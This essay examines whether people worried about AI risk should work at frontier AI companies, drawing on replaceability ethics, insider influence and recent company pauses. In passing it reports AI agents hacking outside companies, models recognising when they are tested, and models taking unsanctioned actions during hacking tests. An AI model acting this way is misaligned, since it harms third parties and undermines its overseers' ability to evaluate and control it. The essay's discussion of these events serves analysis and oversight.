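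Nobody appears to have tracked individual employees' views at a frontier company. The available evidence is what people say about themselves and their colleagues, and it is mixed.

Seeing the technology up close seems to make some people more worried. Coxon told Axios that it used to be science fiction for AI models to recognise when someone is testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Hinton used to think general AI was decades away, but he had shortened his estimate by the time he left Google. These accounts are believable, but outsiders have also watched AI improve. Isolating the effect of working at a frontier company would require comparing how much its staff changed their minds with how much similar researchers elsewhere did over the same years.

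Colleagues could make a person more or less worried about AI risk. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority at a company shapes which views seem reasonable there. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon says that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks well. If people tend to adopt their colleagues' views, the same recruit would become less worried at OpenAI and more worried at Anthropic. Researchers who move between the two would be the best people to study, although those who choose Anthropic may have been growing more worried before they moved.

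Motivated reasoning, the habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to believe, is harder to detect. Kokotajlo thinks it unsurprising that each company concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race to AGI, because its staff have incentives to believe this. That is plausible, but people who resign also have a reason to believe they were right to go, and safety researchers have a professional interest in the problem being serious. His claim is also about who should build AGI rather than how dangerous it is. Someone can become more convinced that their own employer should build it while still thinking that AI might kill everyone, and a survey that measured only p(doom) would miss that change. Coxon saw something like this at Anthropic, where he sometimes felt there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing ahead.

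Money is the easiest of these influences to study, because shares vest on known dates and an employee who leaves before then loses them. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have begun to vest two months later. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Axios points out that others who resigned over safety had worked for years first, and presumably already had their shares.

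Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, departing employees who refused to sign risked losing even their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Cases like his and Coxon's show that some people leave despite the money, but those who stay because of it would not appear in a list of resignations.

Shares can also keep people in their jobs, or keep them quiet, without changing what they believe. Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 offers a way to tell these effects apart. Palazzolo expected it to make many staff millionaires (*Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Kedrosky notes that early employees may have done much better than recent ones, who received their shares at far higher prices. If money has been holding back worried employees, resignations over safety should rise among the early ones once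 they can sell, and much less among recent recruits. If few of the newly rich leave or speak out, either they were never that worried or something other than unvested shares has been keeping them there.

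## Would someone else have done the work anyway?

Besides money, the belief that someone else would do the work anyway can keep a worried person at a frontier company. Nolan reported that when Coxon resigned, he asked other researchers whether they should carry on because "it's happening anyway". Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that is a good reason to take a job, often using an example from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973).

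George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The post will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously. The older man wants George partly because this rival alarms him.

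Applied to AI, the older chemist's argument assumes that the company will get the work done whether or not a particular worried person takes the job, and that whoever took it instead would be less careful. If both assumptions are true, taking the job makes nothing worse and may make things slightly better. The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it.

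The first premise alone removes an objection to taking the job, whether or not a person worries about AI risk. Only the second gives worried people a reason to join that others don't have.

### Is George right to refuse?

Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge an action only by how much good comes of it, would say that George should obviously take the job. On their view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more good, his actions no longer express his convictions, and he loses his integrity.

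The usual reply is that George is being squeamish, and that other people will suffer for it. Williams answered that this treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when it is his judgement that the job is wrong. That seems correct, but the judgement could still be mistaken. Williams himself accepted that high enough stakes can override such reluctance. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. A researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone may feel closer to Jim than to George but, unlike Jim, doesn't know exactly what their choice will achieve.

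In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) accepts that George may refuse but thinks few people are in George's position. He argues that integrity counts against a job only if the job conflicts with a deep commitment that doesn't rest on a mistake. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

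Many worried AI researchers want someone to build advanced AI safely, whereas George wants nobody to develop chemical weapons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is harder to distinguish from George. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company to develop superintelligence given what people know now. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway, though he says this justification has bad versions, such as "I want to be part of the action".

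### What the argument leaves out

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" begins with a scientist in George's position. Glover points out that the scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, would also excuse a hired killer, since somebody will always be willing to take the job. But Glover thinks that consequences decide what is right, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse. Instead he looks for consequences that the scientist has forgotten.

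A scientist with scruples who turns down weapons research can look for something useful to do instead, which a less scrupulous rival probably wouldn't do. Refusing on principle may also make the field slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover accepts that these effects won't always be large enough to justify refusing, so an obscure scientist with a big family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

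Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired. He doubts that anyone can keep up such a deception for long without becoming dishonest in other parts of life. George would hold back chemical weapons only by doing the job worse than his rival, so Glover's doubt is a serious problem for anyone who uses George's case to defend building AI. MacAskill's example of an admirable man in a bad industry, Oskar Schindler, also ran his factories for the Nazis inefficiently on purpose, whereas a worried researcher who trains frontier models as well as possible is not holding back the work.

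### Putting numbers on it

The basic calculation is simple:

net effect = m − p × r

where m is what a person would contribute in the job, p is the probability that the company would otherwise fill the post, and r is what the replacement would contribute. MacAskill imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week in a post where her replacement would save nine. If the charity is certain to fill the post, she makes a difference of one life a week.

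A worried researcher in a capabilities job affects both how soon AGI arrives and how safe it is, so each effect needs its own calculation. Suppose the researcher would contribute 1.0 units of speed and a replacement 0.9, and the company would fill the post with probability 0.8 if the researcher turned it down. The net effect on speed is 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the researcher would also contribute 0.2 units of safety, by noticing problems and speaking up, and the replacement only 0.05, the net effect on safety is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16.

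The job's 0.28 units of speed and 0.16 units of safety can't be compared directly, so they don't show on their own whether it does more harm than good. Suppose a unit of speed brings AGI one day closer, and a unit of safety cuts the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. If each day of delay would also cut that chance by one in a million, because people would have longer to prepare, the job raises the risk overall. If a day of delay would cut it by only half as much, the speed-up adds 0.14 in a million, slightly less than the safety work removes, and the job reduces the risk overall.

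Two people who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether to take a job building frontier AI, and evidence about hiring can't settle their disagreement. Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases may accept some extra risk so that it arrives sooner for people who are ill now, while someone who cares mostly about future generations probably won't accept that risk.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many units of speed come with each unit of safety, so a higher number is worse for anyone who wants AGI to arrive later.

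| Assumption changed | Net speed | Net safety | Speed per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| The company is certain to fill the post | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| The company has only an even chance of filling it | 0.55 | 0.175 | 3.1 |
| The replacement contributes 0.5 units of speed | 0.60 | 0.16 | 3.75 |
| The replacement is just as careful | 0.28 | 0.04 | 7 |

### How replaceable are AI researchers?

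80,000 Hours did a lot to popularise this way of thinking about careers, and later apologised for how it did so. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd admitted that the organisation had sometimes presented a person's direct impact as typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. He wrote that even if replacement halves a person's impact, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". He also now thought that employers often can't find a suitable substitute, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next one.

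In his treatment of harmful industries, MacAskill imagines Sophie taking a job at an oil company to give away her salary, and sees no reason to think she would cause more carbon emissions than her replacement. But he assumes that she would be better than her replacement at saving lives. If the oil company also picks the best candidate, she will presumably be better than her replacement at producing oil.

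The pay at frontier companies suggests that their best researchers are hard to replace, since a company has little reason to pay someone a fortune if the next applicant would do nearly as well for much less. By contrast, far more people want safety jobs than get them, and the runner-up is probably worried about AI too. Hiring a worried applicant instead of the runner-up is therefore most likely to give a company a more careful employee when the job is in capabilities, which is also the work that speeds up AI the most.

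George knew who would get the job if he refused. Real applicants seldom know this, and a recruiter who says the alternative is someone reckless has an obvious interest in being believed.

### What happens to the other candidate

The formula also assumes that the candidate who loses the job doesn't take another one. In his thesis on replaceability, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called this problem the "Iteration Effect": the displaced candidate takes another job, displacing somebody else, who does the same in turn.

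Suppose that frontier companies have a fixed number of jobs and always fill them. A researcher who would contribute 1.0 units of speed beats a candidate who would contribute 0.9 to a job. The losing candidate goes to a rival company and beats someone at 0.8, and so on down to a person at 0.3, who leaves the industry. Each company gains only 0.1, but the industry gains 0.7, so comparing the new recruit with the runner-up would miss six-sevenths of the effect. If the displaced candidate would instead go to a nonprofit that tests AI models, the first researcher's decision to join has a benefit that this comparison also misses.

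We also need to subtract what the researcher would have contributed elsewhere. In the worked example, suppose the researcher could have contributed 0.2 units of safety in a university post that nobody else would have filled. Joining the company then makes AI less safe, because it adds only 0.16 units. Most of Carlsmith's doubts about his own move to Anthropic were about whether he should work elsewhere instead. He was more confident that working there was permissible than that it was the best place for him.

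### When everyone reasons the same way

Suppose a company has 1,000 jobs and the 1,000 best candidates, who would each contribute one unit of speed, are all worried about AI. Another 200 people would take the job and contribute 0.9 units each. If any one of the thousand refuses, the company easily finds a replacement, so each correctly calculates that their net effect is 0.1 units. Those effects add up to 100 units. But if all 1,000 refuse, the company can hire only the other 200, who contribute a total of 180 units instead of 1,000, so the joint effect of the thousand decisions is 820 units.

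Glover doesn't think it helps to respond by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. If the question takes into account that others would take the job, the answer is the same as when asking about one person. Ignoring that fact can lead to terrible decisions, such as a country disarming alone when its enemies won't.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, has more faith in general rules. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that people should ask which rules would be good for others in a similar situation to adopt, partly because anyone's judgement of a particular case may be biased or wrong. Carlsmith considers a related argument, that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all held back. He replies that some competitors say they will continue whatever others do, so a company that stops can't count on them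 to stop too. His reply is stronger for companies than for employees. Worried researchers read the same blogs and take advice from the same organisations, so many of them would probably make similar choices.

One refusal can also lead to others. Glover calls such effects spirals and compares them to a run on a currency, where each person who sells makes others more likely to sell. A single resignation may do nothing, or it may persuade several colleagues to follow. Nobody can reliably predict which will happen, and that is a reason to be wary of claims that a resignation will have no effect.

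Some people instead excuse their work by saying that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which 100 bandits each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead, so that no villager can notice what any single bandit took. The villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, however thinly it is spread. By the same reasoning, if a thousand researchers together bring a catastrophe a year closer, none of them can claim to have done nothing.

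### Founders are harder to replace

Companies usually advertise a post when an employee leaves, but nobody advertises for a replacement when a founder decides not to start a company. Saunders makes this point about the atomic bomb, writing that a huge project doesn't necessarily begin just because the idea exists, since "it takes work to convince people that it can and should be done".

When Altman told Musk in 2015 that AI was going to happen anyway, he was mostly talking about Google. But Google would be building AI whether or not OpenAI existed, so its work can't be subtracted from OpenAI's. OpenAI's net effect depends instead on the probability that someone else would have founded a similar company in its place. If that probability was 0.2, and the other company would have sped up AI by 0.9 units compared with OpenAI's 1.0, the net effect was 1.0 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82 units. Founders can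 still argue that their company makes its rivals behave better.

Carlsmith compares the world with Anthropic to a world without it, and feels worse about the second. He notes that this requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that the comparison may be misleading because the company has hired so many people who care about safety.

Companies also apply the second premise to each other. According to Nolan, Marks said that AI companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors. Each company may sincerely believe that it is the most responsible, but they can't all be right. Saunders thinks anyone who races for this reason should write down in advance what would make them stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for instance, left the atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb.

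### Complicity

Some people think none of these calculations settles whether to take the job. Todd wrote in 80,000 Hours' apology that it is still wrong to shoot someone just before a hitman would. It is also wrong under most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their results. On this view, a person who helps to build something that may kill everyone is complicit, even if the company would have built it just as fast without them. The scrupulous participants in the Swiss experiment seem to have felt something similar, since they avoided harmful work even when a computer would do it instead.

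Glover names this attitude after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks they sometimes make the wrong decision. If refusing does lead to a worse outcome, the harm will probably fall on other people.

That reply is strong when the benefits of taking part are clear, as they are for Jim, but weaker when the benefits depend on a guess about who the next applicant would be. People may also guess in their own favour. A post on the Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog criticises MacAskill's argument about careers in finance and observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do while the harm feels shared and less personal.

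Carlsmith doesn't think working at a harmful institution is always wrong. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, are right to be there. But he treats whether the work is permissible as a separate question from whether its results are good, and for the first question he relies on intuition rather than a detailed argument.

If some worried people stay out of frontier companies because they object to complicity, worried people inside and outside the companies will think differently about responsibility, even if both groups put the same probability on catastrophe. A survey could check this by asking both groups whether George should take the job.

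## The case that worried insiders restrain the companies

Worried people who join a frontier company may hope to do more than be slightly more careful than the next applicant. With enough like-minded colleagues, they might change what the company does, for instance by persuading it to hold back a dangerous model. If that works, fear of AI can be a good reason to help build it. The argument has four premises:

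1. Worried people who join a frontier company gain influence over what it does.
2. They use that influence to make the company more cautious.
3. The caution lasts when it costs the company money or its lead, and rivals don't cancel it out.
4. People outside the company could not have achieved the same thing.

The argument needs all four premises to hold. Someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 24%. A 24% chance might still justify the career, given how much is at stake, but only if the chance of making things worse is small.

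A company can deploy a model cautiously, by testing it for longer or limiting who may use it, and still develop the next one as fast as ever. It can also restrain its speed, by developing more capable models later than it could have. Cautious deployment helps a lot if the main danger is hackers misusing this year's model, but restraint on speed matters more if the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

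### The case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive hopes that its caution will spread to other AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". This strategy can only work if Anthropic's models are good enough to win customers, so on this view the company has to stay near the frontier.

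Carlsmith's essay on joining Anthropic makes a more detailed and more doubtful case. He lists things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, such as publishing safety research on its best models, demonstrating alarming model behaviour and advocating regulation. He thinks their value outweighs the harm of Anthropic's contribution to the race. Some people reply that only a halt to AI development would help, and that people should campaign for one from outside the companies. Carlsmith answers that a leading company's evidence of danger makes a halt more likely, and that someone would also have to use the halt to make AI safer.

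He is one of the most careful advocates of joining, but he has a large reservation about the third premise. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things at significant cost to its business, and especially at crippling cost. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he also thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical leader or employee there. If he was right, even at Anthropic the most worried people have to persuade colleagues who are less worried.

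### Who has influence

OpenAI's board once had about as much formal power over a frontier company as worried people are likely to get. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism.

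The decision lasted five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed their letter too. Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. The staff had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Many also seem to have been loyal to Altman and angry that the board had explained so little.

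It isn't clear that the board dismissed Altman over safety, though people often describe the outcome as a defeat for AI safety. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right if the directors distrusted Altman in general, including on safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether worried directors use their power for caution, and much better evidence that formal power isn't enough when the staff disagree.

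The employees could threaten to leave OpenAI because Microsoft would have let them continue the same work. Worried employees who threaten to stop working on AI have less leverage, because their company can replace many of them and its rivals will keep going regardless. Staff may therefore be able to decide who runs their company but not to slow the race to build AI.

Anthropic's staff may have a more formal say. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Employees worried about AI risk could refuse to help the founders override a cautious trust, but employees thinking mainly of the share price could help them do so.

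Worried insiders also need resources, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting them. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 2% of the total two years later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to a fifth. The team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, had enough influence to get a public promise but could not make the company keep it, even though Sutskever was a co-founder and board member.

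Carlsmith has narrower influence, over the document that sets out how Claude should behave. A commenter on his essay objected that someone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept shares for now, partly because he could give money away and partly for his own security and freedom. Another commenter suggested that shares might help inside the company, because a colleague who argues for caution is more persuasive if caution would cost them money too.

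### Models held back from release

Anthropic's first major act of restraint was to delay releasing Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and, as it later explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. The founders ran the company, so nobody had to persuade management to wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the models already available to the public had narrowed.

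A month before she voted to dismiss Altman, Toner co-wrote a paper that praised this delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety. Anthropic probably did give up something valuable, since Claude might have become the best-known chatbot in the world, as ChatGPT did. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so Anthropic can't have known in mid-2022 how much it was giving up. Anthropic was also a young company with little computing power, so it may have had practical reasons to wait.

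If the decision slowed the race at all, it was for about six months, until another company released a chatbot. Anthropic also became less reticent. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay critical of the company, describes a shift from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military.

Anthropic held back another model in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic's leaders were so worried that they delayed a general release and gave the model only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could develop defences first. But Tech Trenches'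 *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Nine weeks later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a head start, as intended. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay. A model too dangerous to release is good publicity, and a large supplier has good reason to protect its own customers from hackers, so a less worried company might have done much the same.

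A developer can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code, so a withheld model could in principle help build its successor. The Mythos decision is a good example of care in deployment, but it is very little evidence that Anthropic slowed development.

### Safety frameworks and their revisions

Starting in 2023, the leading companies wrote down what they would do if their models became dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company should have in place before its models reach them. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop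 training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind.

Later revisions tightened the companies' policies in some ways and loosened them in others. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Google DeepMind expanded its framework that September to cover models that might resist being shut down. But in April 2025 OpenAI had added a clause that let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

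Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases and a set of explicitly nonbinding safety goals. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month. A company that had just raised that much would have found a long pause very hard to explain, though the timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change.

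The newsletter Memorandum describes what remains as a "dual condition", under which Anthropic would consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. There is a reasonable argument for requiring both. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops and its rivals carry on as before, the most capable model arrives at most three months later than it would have. If the company is behind, stopping does not delay that model. But a leader that pauses will eventually lose the lead, and under this wording its reason to pause then lapses even if the danger has grown.

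Anthropic's most demanding commitment was one of the best possible tests of the third premise. The company dropped it because rivals had not made the same commitment, even though its founders, who were worried about safety, still ran the company.

### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI slowed down briefly in the summer of 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement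 learning run was still on hold.

This was restraint on speed, and it required extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If all its computers were doing monitored work, a fixed budget would cover about 17% less of that work. The Preparedness Framework seems to have had some effect too. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, and it then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

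It's less clear that worried insiders were responsible for the pause. Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, saying that researchers inside OpenAI were seriously concerned. But almost any company whose software had just hacked two other businesses would have stopped to fix it, if only for fear of being sued. Worry may have made the pause longer or more thorough, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

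The pause was also short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after describing the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest training run so far.

Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about his fears (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common, and promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". In the same essay, he explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he believed this was the only way to remain at the frontier.

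Pachocki has about as much influence over the technical direction of a frontier company as a worried scientist could hope for. He doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up research. Yet he is steering OpenAI towards the development that worries him most, because he thinks a company that falls behind will have little say in what happens. This is a problem for the whole argument, because if influence depends on staying at the frontier, people who want to keep their influence have to help the company move fast and can only rarely use that influence to slow it down.

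### Whether a company will slow down alone

Anthropic had by then said that it would not pause by itself. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company called for a way to coordinate a slowdown, but argued that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic would take one of his three proposed steps by itself, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, limits on the rate of progress within democracies and then worldwide, depended on other companies and governments.

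Within about a week, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after Astra, according to three people cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Mowshowitz found the same position on pacing in the October filing, where everything beyond the evaluators has to apply across the industry. He also reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. By his count, Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing power. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing, whatever its founders fear. In November, AP (2026) covered a report that Anthropic was rapidly accelerating its AI development.

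On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work and asking Congress for rules. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The staff being moved far outnumber the 40 or so technical safety staff in the 2025 count, but they are only about 2% of the company. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in general release, so the delay mainly affects deployment, although moving people off other work may slow development a little.

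Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to do the business much harm, and some may have thought that a reputation for care would outweigh any harm it did. That is encouraging for Amodei's race to the top, which depends on caution being good for business. But it also means this delay can't show what Anthropic would do if caution were bad for business.

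| Decision | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of the first Claude | Nearly a year |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of a Mythos-class model | Nine weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
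| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of its next model | Six weeks planned |

Only OpenAI's decisions clearly delayed the training of more capable models, and those decisions followed an accident. At Anthropic, where worried people have had the most control, the delays were mainly to releases.

Defenders of Anthropic can say that this is the sensible choice because stopping alone would achieve so little. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the company ignores many of the effects a pause might have. The three-month calculation above assumed that nobody would react, which could easily be wrong. If a company gave up billions because it thought its own technology was too dangerous, the decision would be hard to dismiss as advertising, and governments or rivals might respond.

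Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted beneath Carlsmith's essay that clear signs of a powerful AI being malign would be enough to make him stop. He was speaking only for himself. If the signs were unclear, his main question would be what a pause could accomplish. The world might take the warning seriously, or it might laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on. Nobody knows which would happen because no leading company has tried it, and each company that waits for better odds leaves the next one without an example to follow.

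### What outsiders could have done

The fourth premise is easiest to defend when only the company knows about the danger. Outsiders could not have warned anyone about Mythos before Anthropic disclosed it. The Trump administration had mostly resisted regulating AI despite years of warnings from campaigners, and Axios credits Anthropic's disclosure with pushing it into acting as a gatekeeper for new models.

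Outsiders have still contributed to much of what the companies now do. The nonprofit METR, then part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's first scaling policy. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests. In both cases the outsiders needed a company willing to work with them, so neither side deserves all the credit.

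Laws are a better test because they can bind every company at once, which removes the excuse that rivals won't stop. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for some catastrophes. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies publicly supported it. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill's enforcement, got some of them, and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, three weeks before the governor signed it. That law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies had begun doing voluntarily.

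Worried insiders can claim some credit for SB 53, since legislators might have hesitated to demand something that no company had tried. But a company's lobbyists may want something different from its scientists. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports both Pachocki's call for mandatory safety standards and a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Bores is not a neutral source, because a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had campaigned against him. If Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting the kind of rule that its own chief scientist says it needs. Pachocki's worry would then have influenced what OpenAI published more than what it lobbied for.

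Some critics think the companies should not be setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Rules that keep every company in its current position do benefit the leader. This is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan closely, but the plan could still be good even if it serves his own interests.

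Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away when it dislikes what they find. Anthropic's evaluators will have only the access Anthropic chooses to give them, unless governments make access compulsory, as Amodei has asked them to do for the other frontier companies.

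## The case that worried insiders speed the companies up

Worried insiders may have delayed a few AI models by weeks, but they may also have brought powerful AI closer, possibly by much more. The safety advocate Joe Rogero wrote in 2025 that he always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier company. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more capable, and that most of their safety work either helps them carry on or gives them an excuse to.

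Worried people could speed up AI by founding rival companies, doing capabilities work, or doing safety research that also improves a company's products. Their presence could make a company look responsible, and their warnings could advertise how powerful its technology is. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

### New rivals

A new company gives the existing ones a competitor to beat, and Anthropic may have had this effect before it sold anything. According to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If Reuters' sources are right, news of Claude hurried OpenAI even though Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time to avoid speeding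 up the race.

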